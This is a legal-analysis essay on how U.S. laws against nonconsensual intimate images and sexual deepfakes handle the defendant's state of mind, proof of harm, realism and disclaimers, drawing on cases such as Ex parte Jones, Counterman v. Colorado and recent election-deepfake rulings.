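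Attaching a name to an unrecognizable body raises a different problem for synthetic images than for authentic ones. If a man posts a private photograph of his former wife's body with her name, the caption reveals whose body it is. If he generates an anonymous nude and adds her name, the picture depicts no real person, and the harm comes from falsely claiming that it is her, which is close to defamation.

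*Free Speech Coalition* also shows the risk of basing liability on a label. The "conveys the impression" provision covered material because of how someone had described it. Once a seller put a lawful film in a misleading box, everyone who later owned it was breaking the law, even those who knew the label was wrong. The Court struck the provision down as substantially overbroad. The Texas wording creates a similar risk, because a stranger's comment could make the person in a picture identifiable after the defendant had posted it.

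A statute that lets a caption establish who is pictured should cover only a defendant who added the identifying information or knowingly shared the picture with it. If a later poster removes the name and shares only the anonymous body, the offense should not apply, because the picture no longer identifies anyone.

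## State of mind and proof of harm

A legislature must decide four things about the defendant's state of mind: whether he must have shared the picture deliberately, what he must have known about the depicted person's consent, whether he must have known that the picture was fake, and whether he must have meant to cause harm. These are separate choices because a defendant can deliberately forward a nude picture without knowing whether the person in it consented or whether the scene ever took place, and without wishing that person harm.

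For each element of the offense, the legislature must decide what state of mind prosecutors have to prove. A person intends a result if he wants it, and acts knowingly if he is practically certain of the result or aware of the relevant fact. He is reckless if he is aware of a substantial risk and ignores it, and negligent if he was unaware of the risk but should have noticed it. Under strict liability, his state of mind makes no difference. The difference between recklessness and negligence matters most in free speech cases, because only the reckless person realized that he might be doing wrong.

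### "Reasonably should have known"

The Vermont, Illinois, Minnesota and Indiana laws all require deliberate sharing, and none requires the defendant to know that a picture is fake. Only Vermont's requires actual knowledge of the lack of consent and, for the basic offense, an intent to hurt or pressure the subject. The other three use the wording "reasonably should have known", which sets a negligence standard.

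Minnesota nearly lost its law over the wording. In *State of Minnesota vs. Michael Anthony Casillas* (2019), three judges of the Minnesota Court of Appeals struck down the statute and reversed the conviction because the law both allowed conviction for negligence and did not require intent to harm. They relied on two recent Minnesota Supreme Court decisions that had invalidated laws on disturbing public meetings and on harassment by mail, partly because those laws punished negligent speakers.

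The appeals judges were thinking of people who come across nude pictures online. Many people in such pictures are happy for others to share them, including activists who bare their breasts to protest decency laws and celebrities who leak their own sex tapes. A viewer often cannot tell these pictures from ones posted out of spite, and reasonable people will disagree about which ones look private. The trial judge in Casillas's case had said that an expectation of privacy was inherent in the sexual act shown, and a jury that agreed could treat almost any sexual picture as private.

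Casillas himself was guilty under any state-of-mind standard, since his former girlfriend had warned him not to release the video. He could raise the argument only under the overbreadth rule.

The Minnesota Supreme Court reversed in 2020. It emphasized that a defendant must "intentionally" disseminate the image, so the law does not cover accidental, negligent or even reckless distribution. That does not fully answer the appeals court, because "intentionally" applies only to the act of sharing. Someone who reposts a picture in the careless belief that its subject released it has still shared it intentionally. The justices also distinguished their earlier decision on mail harassment because this law covers only private sexual images.

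### Texas and *Ex parte Jones*

Texas passed its law in 2015, partly because of testimony from Hollie Toups, whose intimate photographs someone had posted online, according to the Texas Tribune's *Appeals court strikes down Texas revenge porn law* (2018). The offense carried up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine. The state had to prove that the defendant intentionally disclosed an intimate picture without the subject's consent, that he obtained it or someone created it in circumstances where she reasonably expected privacy, that the disclosure harmed her, and that it revealed her identity. In the statute, the word "intentionally" appeared only next to "discloses".

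Prosecutors in Smith County charged Jordan Jones with disclosing a photograph of a woman's genitals, and named embarrassment as the harm. The trial judge rejected his pretrial challenge to the law, but the Texas Court of Appeals held in *Ex Parte Jordan Bartlett Jones* in April 2018 that the law failed strict scrutiny and was overbroad.

The court explained the problem with a hypothetical. Adam takes a topless photograph of his girlfriend Barbara after promising never to show it to anyone. After she has an affair and they break up, he emails it without comment to several friends. One of them, Charlie, has never met Barbara, likes the picture and forwards it. It reaches Donna, who works with Barbara and shows it to their supervisor, who fires Barbara. Charlie knows nothing about Adam's promise and has no way to tell that the picture didn't come from a public website. Because the law covered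 any picture that someone had *created* in private circumstances, Charlie had committed the same crime as Adam. The court suggested that the legislature could at least require the person sharing the picture to know what made it private.

Three years later, the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest criminal court, reversed that decision in *Ex Parte Jordan Jones* (2021). It agreed that the law is content-based and subject to strict scrutiny, but held that the law survives that scrutiny when construed narrowly.

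The judges first limited their review to the offense in the indictment. Prosecutors had alleged that Jones himself obtained the photograph in private circumstances, so the court did not rule on the "or created" wording that had exposed Charlie to prosecution. The omission mattered because those words were the main reason the lower court had struck the law down.

The court then considered the remaining elements separately. Grammatically, "intentionally" could not apply to the words about consent, which came before it. But if no state of mind applied to consent, the law would impose strict liability for an act that the Constitution usually protects. Texas law presumes that a crime requires some culpable state of mind unless its definition plainly says otherwise, so the court required the state to prove that the defendant knew of the lack of consent or consciously disregarded a substantial risk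 of it. It cited *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), in which a company had shipped films featuring Traci Lords, an underage performer. Read literally, the federal law required only that a defendant knew he was shipping something. The Supreme Court held that he must also know the performer was a minor. Otherwise, a clerk who returned a customer's film without looking at it could be guilty of distributing child pornography.

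The Texas court also required that the defendant knowingly or recklessly revealed who was in the picture, so he would not be guilty merely because a stranger later named her. The court added no mental-state requirement to the privacy element, reasoning that the same facts would prove both the subject's expectation of privacy and the defendant's awareness of it. A man who promised secrecy or hacked an account knows that the picture is private. If a picture appears in his inbox with nothing to suggest that it is private, the state cannot prove the privacy element.

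Under this reading, Charlie is innocent, and Donna probably is too, although she did the most direct damage. The court admitted that the law does not cover people who forward such pictures without knowing that the person shown did not consent, and suggested that victims could use copyright law against them. Copyright is a weak substitute because it generally belongs to whoever took the photograph, so Barbara would have no claim over a picture that Adam took. The victim of a synthetic image is often worse off because she did not make the picture, though she may own the copyright in the photograph that someone altered.

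The court declined to require intent to harm. Jones had argued that Texas could punish only intentional, serious harm. The court agreed that such a law would be less restrictive but said it would not address the harm inherent in any violation of sexual privacy.

The court marked its opinion in *Jones* as not for publication, which limits its weight as precedent. In November 2021 the Texas Court of Appeals adopted the same construction in *Ex parte Julie Ann Fairchild-Porche*, reversing a Harris County judge who had ruled for the defendant. TDCAA (2021), the Texas association of prosecutors, reported that one judge wrote separately about the unpublished status of *Jones*.

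### How Texas rewrote its own law

By then the legislature had changed the text. The House Research Organization's *Revising civil, criminal liability for disclosure of intimate visual material* (2019) recorded a concern that the high court might strike down the entire statute if lawmakers did not amend it. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 98* originally required an intent to "harass, annoy, alarm, abuse, torment, or embarrass" the subject. The final version requires "intent to harm" instead. It also requires that the defendant knew or had reason to believe the picture was private. The 2021 decisions concerned the old text, so they did not test these changes.

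Texas made the opposite choice for synthetic images. Its 2023 offense covered only videos "created with the intent to deceive" (Texas Legislature, *S.B. No. 1361*), and a 2025 amendment deleted that phrase. The table compares the versions.

| Texas law | State of mind about consent | Intent to harm | Proof of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic images, 2015 text as the appeals court read it in 2018 | None | Not required | Required |
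| Authentic images, same text as construed in 2021 | Knew or was reckless | Not required | Required |
| Authentic images, since September 2019 | None stated | Required | Required |
| Synthetic images, since September 2025 | None stated; the defendant must knowingly produce or distribute the image | Not required | Not required |

Texas now requires proof of intent to harm when the picture is real but not when it is fake. A man who shows his friends an authentic nude of his former wife to impress them has a defense under the Texas Penal Code's *Unlawful Disclosure or Promotion of Intimate Visual Material* (2025), because he did not intend to harm her. If he shows them a convincing fake, electronically and without her consent, he has no such defense under the Texas Penal Code's *Unlawful Production or Distribution of Certain Sexually Explicit Media* (2025). Yet the offense is a felony for the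 authentic picture and usually a misdemeanor for the fake. This pattern is hard to defend, because the case law gives a state more support for punishing disclosure of authentic images.

A Texas court could repair part of the newer law by following *Jones*. The newer law also places the words about consent before "knowingly", so a judge could again presume that the state must prove at least recklessness. Minnesota's appeals court concluded that it could not make a similar repair, because the legislature had expressly written a negligence standard. Courts can supply a missing standard more easily than they can remove an express one. A legislature that wants its law to survive should state the standard it wants, and "reasonably should have known" is the riskiest choice.

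### *Counterman v. Colorado*

The Supreme Court made that wording riskier in 2023. Over two years, Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to Coles Whalen, a musician who never replied. When she blocked him, he opened new accounts. One message told her to die. She became afraid to walk alone and canceled performances. Colorado's courts upheld his stalking conviction after asking whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, but not whether Counterman understood them that way.

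In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court sent the case back by a vote of seven to two. States may punish "true threats", meaning serious expressions of an intent to commit violence, because the First Amendment does not protect them. But Justice Kagan's opinion for the Court held that the state must prove the speaker had some awareness that his words were threatening. SCOTUSblog explains that she worried people would keep quiet about harmless things for fear that a court would misread them. Kagan accepted that the rule will let some people who make real threats go free, but tried to limit this by choosing recklessness, the least demanding of the three standards that look at what the speaker actually thought.

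*Counterman* is about threats and does not mention intimate images, but a defendant can still build a strong argument on it. If a state may not punish even unprotected speech on a showing of negligence, it should not be able to punish protected speech that way, and most courts have treated intimate images as protected. The concern about self-censorship in *Counterman* also troubled Minnesota's appeals court. Courts upheld the Illinois, Minnesota and Indiana laws before *Counterman*, so they did not have to answer this argument.

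States can reply that *Counterman* dealt with speech that a state may punish without passing strict scrutiny, whereas a law that has passed strict scrutiny is already justified in another way. Smolla (2023) sees the case as part of a resurgence of categorical thinking about the First Amendment. If that is right, courts may hesitate to carry a rule from one category of speech to another. States can also argue that the defendant's mistake is different in kind, because a speaker cannot always predict how a stranger will take a remark, but someone holding a nude picture can often ask the person in it or easily keep it private. Private people can also generally win damages for defamation by proving negligence, so the Constitution does not require recklessness for every kind of harmful speech.

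The last point is weaker here because it concerns civil damages, and these laws can send people to prison. Older criminal cases help the states more. The Supreme Court requires some guilty knowledge in prosecutions for obscenity and child sexual abuse material, but an obscenity defendant need only know the character of the material, not that it is legally obscene. Anyone who posts a nude picture after looking at it knows what it shows. But under these laws the crime depends on the subject's refusal, not on anything in the picture itself, and the person posting it may have no way to see that refusal.

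The defense has the stronger argument for criminal laws, though a court could reasonably disagree. Requiring proof of recklessness would also make most prosecutions only slightly harder. Casillas had threatened his victim, and a defendant who broke a promise or used a stolen password will struggle to claim that he suspected nothing.

Some scholars doubt that *Counterman* should have been treated as a threat case, since the jury had convicted the defendant of stalking. Justice Sotomayor wrote separately that repeated unwanted contact raises fewer free speech concerns than a single remark. Mary Anne Franks was counsel for the First Amendment Scholars (2023), who filed a brief supporting Colorado. Her opponents in the debate over intimate images want laws to require a state of mind well beyond recklessness.

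### The dispute over intent to harass

The ACLU, whose lawyers represented the booksellers in the Arizona case, has long argued that these laws should apply only to people who mean to harass or harm the person shown. The Illinois Supreme Court found in 2019 that most states required some malicious purpose and that only four, including Illinois, had chosen to leave it out. Alabama's law is typical. It covers distribution with intent to "harass, threaten, coerce, or intimidate" the subject, according to C.A. Goldberg's *States with Revenge Porn Laws*, a list kept by a law firm that represents victims.

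An intent requirement protects people who share a picture for reasons other than cruelty. A woman who shows a friend an unwanted nude from a date would be safe, and so would a journalist or an archivist. Bethany Austin, the Illinois defendant, could have told a jury that she wanted to defend her reputation. The requirement also keeps thoughtless forwarding from being a felony.

Franks and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, the victims' organization she leads, think that requiring proof of intent to distress the victim protects the wrong people. Many offenders post for money, for status among their friends or because they find it funny. In 2014 a California highway patrol officer admitted to investigators that he had taken nude photographs from the phones of women he arrested and sent them to colleagues, in what he described as a game. He had good reason to hope the women would never find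 out, so a prosecutor would have struggled to prove that he meant to distress them. In the Initiative's 2017 survey, most people who admitted sharing an intimate image said they had not intended to hurt anyone. Offenders have an obvious motive to say this, but they would also say it to jurors at trial.

Franks also argues that the wrong is the violation of privacy, as when a hospital clerk sells patient records without caring what happens to the patients. Franks (2021) defended Indiana's law, which has no intent requirement, as a narrow privacy regulation. *When Free Speech and Privacy Collide* compares three state laws with the model statute she drafted, which requires that the defendant knew of the lack of consent or recklessly disregarded it. The Supreme Court later chose the same standard for threats.

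The ACLU's side can cite *Counterman* for the Court's insistence on the speaker's own state of mind. Franks's side can point out that the Court considered requiring purpose and declined, even though the crime was threatening violence. There is also a middle reading, in which the recklessness the Court required about the threatening nature of the messages comes close to recklessness about harm. A cautious legislature could require recklessness about both consent and harm. Few defendants who knew that the person depicted had refused consent could plausibly deny knowing that disclosure might cause harm.

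The rulings on authentic images support Franks's view of what the Constitution requires, since courts upheld the Illinois, Minnesota, Indiana and old Texas laws even though none required intent to harm. Two appeals courts struck down laws partly for lacking that requirement, but both decisions were overturned. Requiring intent to harm still makes a law safer, though no court of last resort has treated it as essential.

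How much an intent-to-harm requirement adds depends partly on how the statute defines harm. Minnesota makes the offense a felony if the defendant intended to harass, and defines harassing as an act that would have a substantial adverse effect on a reasonable person's safety, security *or privacy*. Almost anyone who knowingly posts a private sexual picture intends such an act. Texas defines harm nearly as broadly, as anything reasonably regarded as loss, disadvantage or injury. Jurors may also infer bad intent from the act of posting, in which case the requirement protects unpopular defendants less than its supporters hope.

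For synthetic images, a strict intent requirement would exclude many of the main offenders: boys who make fakes of classmates as a joke, forum members who sell them, and fans who make them of celebrities they admire. Vermont's law also covers people who act for profit, but that would still leave out the boys. Minnesota's approach of grading the offense seems the better compromise. Recklessness about consent is enough for the basic crime, and intent to harass or profit raises the penalty.

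### Requiring proof of harm

A legislature can also narrow a law by adding a harm requirement. Texas still requires proof that the victim was actually harmed when the image is authentic, while Vermont requires proof that the disclosure would harm a reasonable person. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a law with neither requirement, writing that the harm "largely speaks for itself".

Requiring proof of actual harm limits a law to cases where someone was hurt, and such harm is the strongest justification for limiting speech. When the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down a mail-harassment law in 2019, it objected that the law punished many messages that had done no harm. Research so far lacks evidence that labeled fakes injure the people shown when nobody believes they are real, but requiring this proof could supply that evidence in each case.

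Requiring proof of harm is hard on victims, however. A woman may have to describe her distress in court, and the defense can search her medical history for other causes. Whether a post is a crime could depend on how easily the victim is distressed. A victim who has not yet discovered the picture has no distress to report, even if thousands of people have seen it. The requirement also did little to narrow the Texas law, since prosecutors charged Jones on the basis of embarrassment, which almost every victim feels.

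Vermont's reasonable-person test avoids most of these problems. The jury considers the picture and how the defendant distributed it, and doesn't need the victim's account of her feelings. The test would screen out trivial cases, such as a barely visible nipple in a family snapshot, and it gives the state something to cite under strict scrutiny. It would not resolve the dispute over labeled fakes, because jurors would have to decide for themselves how harmful such images are.

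For a digital forgery of an adult, the federal Take It Down Act requires prosecutors to show either that the defendant intended the publication to cause psychological, financial or reputational harm or that it did cause such harm. Someone who posts a fake for fun can therefore be guilty if it harms the person depicted, and someone who posts one out of malice can be guilty even if it causes no harm. Texas requires both intent and harm for authentic images, and neither person would be guilty under that standard.

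### Two people who make mistakes

Suppose a man receives a fake nude of a coworker in a group chat. He thinks it is a real photograph that was leaked, knows she would hate for anyone to see it, and forwards it because he finds it funny. Suppose also that a woman finds a nude on a forum with a caption saying that its subject enjoys the attention. She believes the caption, which the subject's angry former boyfriend wrote, and reposts the picture. The table shows how each requirement would affect these two people if it were added to a law that covers both authentic and synthetic images.

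| The state must prove that the defendant | Man who thinks the fake is real | Woman who believes the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Knew there was no consent | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Knew or was reckless about consent | Guilty | Not guilty, unless she saw signs that the caption was false and ignored them |
| Knew or reasonably should have known there was no consent | Guilty | Depends on whether a jury finds her belief reasonable |
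| Knew that the image was fake | Not guilty | Not guilty if she took the image for real |
| Intended to harass the subject | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |

A law should not require proof that the defendant knew the image was fake unless the state is relying on defamation or false light. The guilty-mind requirement protects people whose conduct would have been innocent if the facts were as they believed. A man who shares a fake intimate image of a coworker, believing it is real, has no moral excuse, because he thinks he is exposing the coworker's body.

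A defendant who believed the image was authentic can still escape liability if a state has separate statutes for authentic and synthetic images and the second requires knowledge of falsity. Florida's 2022 law has a milder version of this problem, since it requires that the defendant knew or reasonably should have known that the picture had been altered. The Texas deepfake law leaves the point open. A defendant could argue that "knowingly" distributing "deep fake media" means knowing that it is fake, much as the Supreme Court read "knowingly" to cover the performer's age in *X-Citement Video*. The state would answer that his ignorance was not innocent, because he thought he was distributing a real intimate image. A drafter can settle the matter with a clause stating that the defendant's belief about the image's authenticity is irrelevant.

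A belief that the picture is real sometimes matters, but only because of what it implies about consent. For example, a man who mistakes a fake of an actress for a scene from one of her films thinks she agreed to its release. A recklessness standard already protects him if his belief was honest and he had noticed no reason to doubt it.

The woman is harder to judge. Under a negligence standard, the verdict depends on what jurors think a reasonable person would assume about nude pictures, and jurors' views vary. *Deconstructing the Statutory Landscape* (2020) observes that earlier generations might have thought that anyone who shared such a picture accepted the risk that it would spread. A jury with that view would acquit people who deserve conviction, while a jury with the Minnesota trial judge's view might convict her. Under a recklessness standard, jurors would have a clearer question to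 decide, which is whether she noticed a real risk and went ahead anyway.

Honest mistakes about consent should be less common with synthetic images than with authentic ones. A viewer may assume that the subject of an authentic nude posted it herself, but few people ask to appear in a fake one. Someone who knows that a picture is fake therefore usually has a reason to doubt that the subject agreed, and prosecutors can use that knowledge as evidence of recklessness. Exceptions include couples who make these pictures together and performers who license their likenesses. Texas handles these cases badly because it recognizes only consent that the subject gave in a signed written agreement. A husband whose wife told him to send a fake of her to a friend has no valid consent there, even though he correctly believes that she agreed.

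A recklessness standard does not cover someone who forwards everything he receives without ever thinking about consent. He may cause as much damage as the man in the group chat, but a criminal law that covered him would need a negligence standard, which *Counterman* has put in doubt. A civil claim for damages or removal is a safer way to reach him, because courts accept negligence more readily when the defendant risks paying damages rather than going to prison.

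## Realism, deception and disclaimers

The man in the group chat and the woman on the forum were both mistaken about a picture. But if a man posts a lifelike fake nude of a coworker with the caption "made with AI", nobody who reads the caption is mistaken, and he can argue that he has not legally wronged her. The strength of that argument depends on what the legislature was trying to prevent.

### Two accounts of the wrong

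A defendant who clearly labeled the image as fake has a good argument if the wrong is deceiving viewers, because the label corrects the false impression for most of them. But the label does not prevent the wrong if it is sexual exposure or degradation. A woman whose colleagues saw the labeled image still has to work with people who have looked at what appears to be her naked body.

A legislature can care about both, but most clauses of its statute will follow from one account or the other.

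| Clause or situation | Law against deception | Law against sexual exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Viewers would take the picture, as posted, for a record of something that happened | The picture itself looks like a photograph or recording of the person |
| Clear label or caption | Ends liability | Makes no difference |
| Defendant thought the fake was real | Not guilty, because he was not lying | Guilty if he knew or was reckless about the lack of consent |
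| Someone else crops off the label and reposts | Only the second poster is guilty | Both are guilty |
| Source of the harm | What viewers believe | What viewers see |

A statute is easy to attack when its findings and its scope address different harms. If the legislature's findings mention only deception but the law also punishes labeled fakes, a defendant will argue that a labeling rule would have served the same purpose while restricting less speech. Under strict scrutiny, that argument can be enough to defeat the law. If the findings mention exposure but the law exempts labeled fakes, the defendant will argue that the state cannot consider exposure very serious if a label makes it legal.

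### What *Alvarez* requires of a law against lies

At his first meeting as a member of a California water district board in 2007, Xavier Alvarez introduced himself as a retired marine with a Medal of Honor, though he had never served. The Stolen Valor Act made it a crime to falsely claim a military decoration, with up to a year in prison for lying about the Medal of Honor. The Supreme Court struck the law down by six votes to three in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012).

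In United States v. Alvarez, the government argued that the First Amendment does not protect false statements as such. Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, disagreed. The state may punish fraud and perjury, and people may sue for defamation, but in each case the lie does a further harm that the law recognizes, such as cheating a buyer or corrupting a trial. The Stolen Valor Act punished lying about military medals without requiring any such harm, even if someone whispered the lie at home. Kennedy also thought the truth was an adequate remedy. Once the lie came out, people ridiculed Alvarez online and a fellow board member called for his resignation, and the government could publish a database of medal winners to expose other impostors.

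Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, supplied the other two votes and applied a milder test, close to intermediate scrutiny. He noted that laws against lying usually require proof of specific harm to identifiable victims, or apply only where such harm is especially likely, and he thought Congress could write a narrower law. Congress did so in 2013, covering only people who lie about a medal to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit. Because neither opinion had a majority, states can still argue that Breyer's test governs lies about facts that anyone can check.

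A convincing fake nude meets the *Alvarez* requirement more easily than a false claim to a medal does. It has an identifiable victim, and defamation law already recognizes injuries such as a lost job. The truth is also a weaker remedy for the victim. A database can show who won a medal, but no public record can prove that a woman never posed nude, and each denial draws attention to the picture. However, this reasoning covers only pictures that viewers believe are real. A clearly labeled fake is not a lie, so a state that punishes it must rely on the exposure account.

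### Election deepfakes in California and Hawaii

Most of the recent rulings on labels concern elections. In 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr. Reagan, posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice said things she had never said. California's AB 2839, passed that year, restricted "materially deceptive" election content, meaning digitally made or altered audio or video that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. Among other things, it covered depictions of candidates reasonably likely to harm their reputations or electoral prospects. The law exempted satire and parody only if they carried a disclaimer, in text of a set size, disclosing the manipulation.

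Kohls sued, along with the humorist Kelly Chang Rickert and the Babylon Bee, a satirical news site. In its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California permanently barred the state from enforcing the law against them.

Judge John Mendez objected to the disclaimer on two grounds. The required lettering was so large that the disclaimer would fill the screen in many videos, and he thought making it mandatory would "kill the joke". The disclaimer was also compelled speech, which triggers strict scrutiny even when the required words are true. California replied that the law did not cover parody, because nobody takes parody for an authentic record. But the state had earlier told the court that a voter could have believed the Harris video, and at oral argument its lawyer would not say whether the law covered the video.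 Mendez took that uncertainty as a sign that the law was too vague.

The state then asked the judge to strike only the lettering requirement. He refused, partly because the remaining rule would have required labels on satire but not on serious media intended to deceive. That reason is weak because the law aimed to ban the worst of the deceptive media outright.

Mendez listed several measures less restrictive than AB 2839. California could punish only false speech that actually causes a recognized harm, such as voter intimidation, or only demonstrable falsehoods about when, where and how to vote. It could limit lawsuits to candidates who had suffered harm, whereas AB 2839 let anyone who received the content sue. It could also rely on existing defamation, privacy and copyright law and on fact-checking by platform users, and run its own educational campaigns.

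Hawaii's Act 191 was narrower in some respects. It covered only communications supporting or opposing a candidate or ballot question, applied from February of each election year, and required recklessness. Anyone could avoid liability with a disclaimer, but in a video the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as the largest other text. Someone who altered existing material also had to cite the original.

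The Babylon Bee challenged this law too, with Dawn O'Brien, who posts about politics. O'Brien wanted to share an AI-generated picture of Governor Josh Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels", and she refused to label it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) barred state officials from enforcing the law at all.

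Judge Shanlyn Park repeated Mendez's line about the joke. She treated the disclaimer requirement as content-based in itself because it changes what the speaker says. The state argued that satire cannot mislead a reasonable viewer, but people had mistaken the Babylon Bee's articles for news, and fact-checkers had investigated them. Park also found the recklessness requirement too subjective to guide speakers or prosecutors, because it made speakers estimate the risk of harming a candidate's "electoral prospects".

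Park considered counterspeech and education workable alternatives. Hawaii's own expert agreed that people with better media skills are less likely to believe political deepfakes, and objected mainly that teaching them costs more than a ban. Park answered that, under Supreme Court precedent, a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. Hawaii also offered no evidence that its existing laws on defamation and false information about voting were inadequate. The legislative history did not show whether lawmakers had considered an alternative.

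### Montana and Minnesota

Montana's 2025 law applies to AI-generated content that depicts a candidate or party with intent to injure their reputation or otherwise deceive a voter. Campaigns may not run such advertisements within 60 days of an election without a specified disclaimer, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* quotes the law's sponsor, state senator Janet Ellis, as saying that it "just requires disclosure".

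The dispute concerned campaign mailers from a political committee run by Dan Bartel, a former legislator. AI-generated pictures in the mailers showed candidates holding pride flags and wearing preferred-pronoun pins, and one candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump. *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), by the committee's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, describes the pictures as criticism of voting records. Three candidates complained, and Montana's election regulator investigated for months. The institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* reports that he accepted just before the hearing that the mailers were satire.

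Judge Susan Watters went ahead with the case and held on September 16, 2026, that Montana's AI campaign ad law was based on content and viewpoint and was probably not narrowly tailored, although protecting elections is a compelling interest (AI Challenge Watch, *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*). Her preliminary injunction protects only Bartel and his committee (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*). Describing the law as a disclosure rule did not save it. A critic who leaves out the disclaimer still faces civil penalties and possible prosecution.

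Montana's law also mixes the two accounts of why deepfakes are wrong. The preamble to the Montana Legislature's *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* compares a deepfake to forcing a person to say or do something in a recording. A disclaimer does not remedy that wrong, yet the law allows any deepfake that carries one.

A label helped Minnesota defend its 2023 election law, which bans spreading deepfakes with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election (Goldman, *Court Denies Preliminary Injunction Against Minnesota's Anti-"Deepfakes" Law*, 2025). The law covers only deepfakes so realistic that a reasonable person would believe them. Kohls and state representative Mary Franson challenged the law, and in February 2026 the Eighth Circuit left it in force. Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for an injunction, which undercut her claim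 of urgency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

Kohls lost because he had no standing to sue. He marks his videos as parody, and the law does not cover a video that a reasonable person would recognize as fake, so he faced no real threat of prosecution. In Hawaii, the plaintiffs had standing because they intended to post without the required disclaimer.

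A label in any wording can take a video outside Minnesota's definition, as long as a reasonable viewer can tell the video is fake. That seems to be the safest way to write a law against deception, but the Eighth Circuit has not decided whether Minnesota's law is constitutional.

### How far these rulings apply to intimate images

The California, Hawaii and Montana rulings all concerned speech about politicians, which the First Amendment protects most strongly. Defendants in intimate-image cases will cite them, but a fake nude of someone outside politics, such as a nurse, has no bearing on an election. A fake nude of a senator is a harder case because it may be satire.

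The two kinds of law also protect different interests. All voters share an interest in honest elections, but it is hard to show that one video damaged that interest. The election laws therefore punished likely harm or the risk of harm, which troubled both Mendez and Park. A law on intimate images protects the person in the picture, and a jury can usually identify what happened to her. Mendez even suggested a statute of that kind, under which only people harmed by the falsehood could sue.

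Less restrictive measures such as fact-checking and media education work against false beliefs, but they are poorly suited to fake nudes, because viewers who are told that a picture is fabricated still see it. A better objection is that tort law already exists, but defamation law probably does not cover labeled fakes, and courts in Illinois, Minnesota and Indiana have already rejected the argument that lawsuits are an adequate substitute when the image is authentic.

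The California law also discriminated by viewpoint because it punished only depictions that hurt a candidate. A law on intimate images avoids this problem if it covers flattering and insulting pictures alike. Drafters therefore have another reason, besides vagueness, to leave out the word "degrading", because a ban on only degrading nudes would favor one message about the person over another.

Other parts of the election-law rulings do apply to intimate-image laws. All the election laws were limited in some way by realism or deception, but judges still found three of them content-based and applied strict scrutiny. A realism requirement makes an intimate-image law narrower but does not change the test. The Hawaii law covered anything made with "digital technology", which could include the smallest edit. This is another reason to define the finished picture rather than the software. A legislature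 should record which alternatives it considered and why they fall short.

Park's ruling also affects a law that requires recklessness about harm, because a clause about "the risk of harming" someone would invite the same vagueness challenge. The clause would be safer if it specified the harm to the person in the picture, such as severe emotional distress or the loss of a job.

### Clauses that refuse a disclaimer defense

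California Civil Code section 1708.86, enacted in 2019, lets people sue over realistic fake depictions of themselves nude or in sexual conduct. New York's Civil Rights Law section 52-c, enacted in 2020, does much the same. Nearly identical clauses in the two laws provide that a disclaimer is not a defense, whether it states that the person's inclusion was unauthorized or that the person took no part in making the material. Both legislatures therefore treated the harm as one of exposure, at least for this purpose.

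The wording mentions disclaimers in the material itself, so it may not cover a caption underneath. It may also not cover a bare "AI" label, which does not expressly state that the picture was unauthorized or that the person took no part. These gaps probably make no difference, because nothing else in either statute makes a label a defense. But a defendant could argue that the legislature named two kinds of disclaimer and so left the others available as defenses. A simpler clause would provide that no label, caption or other statement that the picture is fake is a defense.

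A label can even help the plaintiff, because liability under both statutes depends partly on whether the defendant knew, or should have known, that the person had not consented. A defendant who writes "unauthorized" across a picture comes close to admitting that knowledge.

No appellate court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment permits these clauses. Two of the rulings on morphed images offer some support, because Dean Boland and Jeffrey Anderson both lost even though nobody was deceived. Boland's audiences knew that his exhibits were altered, and Anderson's half-sister knew that the picture he sent her was false. But the courts relied on the victims being children.

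*Hustler v. Falwell* is the best precedent for a defendant. The magazine's parody described the preacher Jerry Falwell having drunken sex with his mother, and it carried a small-print disclaimer at the bottom saying it was not to be taken seriously. The Supreme Court held that Falwell could not recover damages for emotional distress. A state can distinguish the case because Falwell was a public figure and the sexual content was text, not a lifelike picture of him. The state has the better argument when a photorealistic picture shows a private person, though it would be asking a court to extend existing rulings.

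States also have reason to distrust labels because they are easy to remove. In July 2024 Elon Musk reposted Kohls's Harris video without saying that it was a parody, and his post reached far more people than the original. Someone can crop an "AI" mark off a nude even more easily. This risk helps justify banning labeled images, but it is a poor main justification because under *Free Speech Coalition* a state may not ban speech merely because other people may misuse it.

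### How realistic the picture has to be

A law against deception would naturally apply only to pictures that a reasonable person would believe. Louisiana's 2023 law on sexual deepfakes, for example, covers media that would falsely appear to a reasonable observer to be an authentic record. It excludes media with a clear disclosure, visible throughout, from which a reasonable person would understand that the event was not real. The federal Take It Down Act covers images that a reasonable person, viewing them as a whole, could not tell from authentic ones, which leaves room to argue about whether a label counts as part of the image.

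A law against exposure needs a realism requirement for a different reason. A lifelike picture, unlike a story or a drawing, gives viewers the impression of looking at the woman's body, even if they know a computer made it. The jury should therefore disregard any label or caption, and could ask whether an ordinary viewer would take the picture for a photograph or recording.

The word "ordinary" matters because fakes often contain small errors. Under a strict reading of "indistinguishable", a defendant could point to a sixth finger or a distorted earring and argue that a careful viewer would have noticed, even though the woman's colleagues would miss it while scrolling on their phones. California and New York avoid this problem by requiring only that the picture "realistically" depict the person, though that word gives jurors less guidance.

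Either wording is easier to apply than the tests in the election laws, because jurors can see for themselves whether a picture looks like a photograph. The election laws required them to predict whether viewers would get a joke, and the Babylon Bee's history shows that some viewers often do not.

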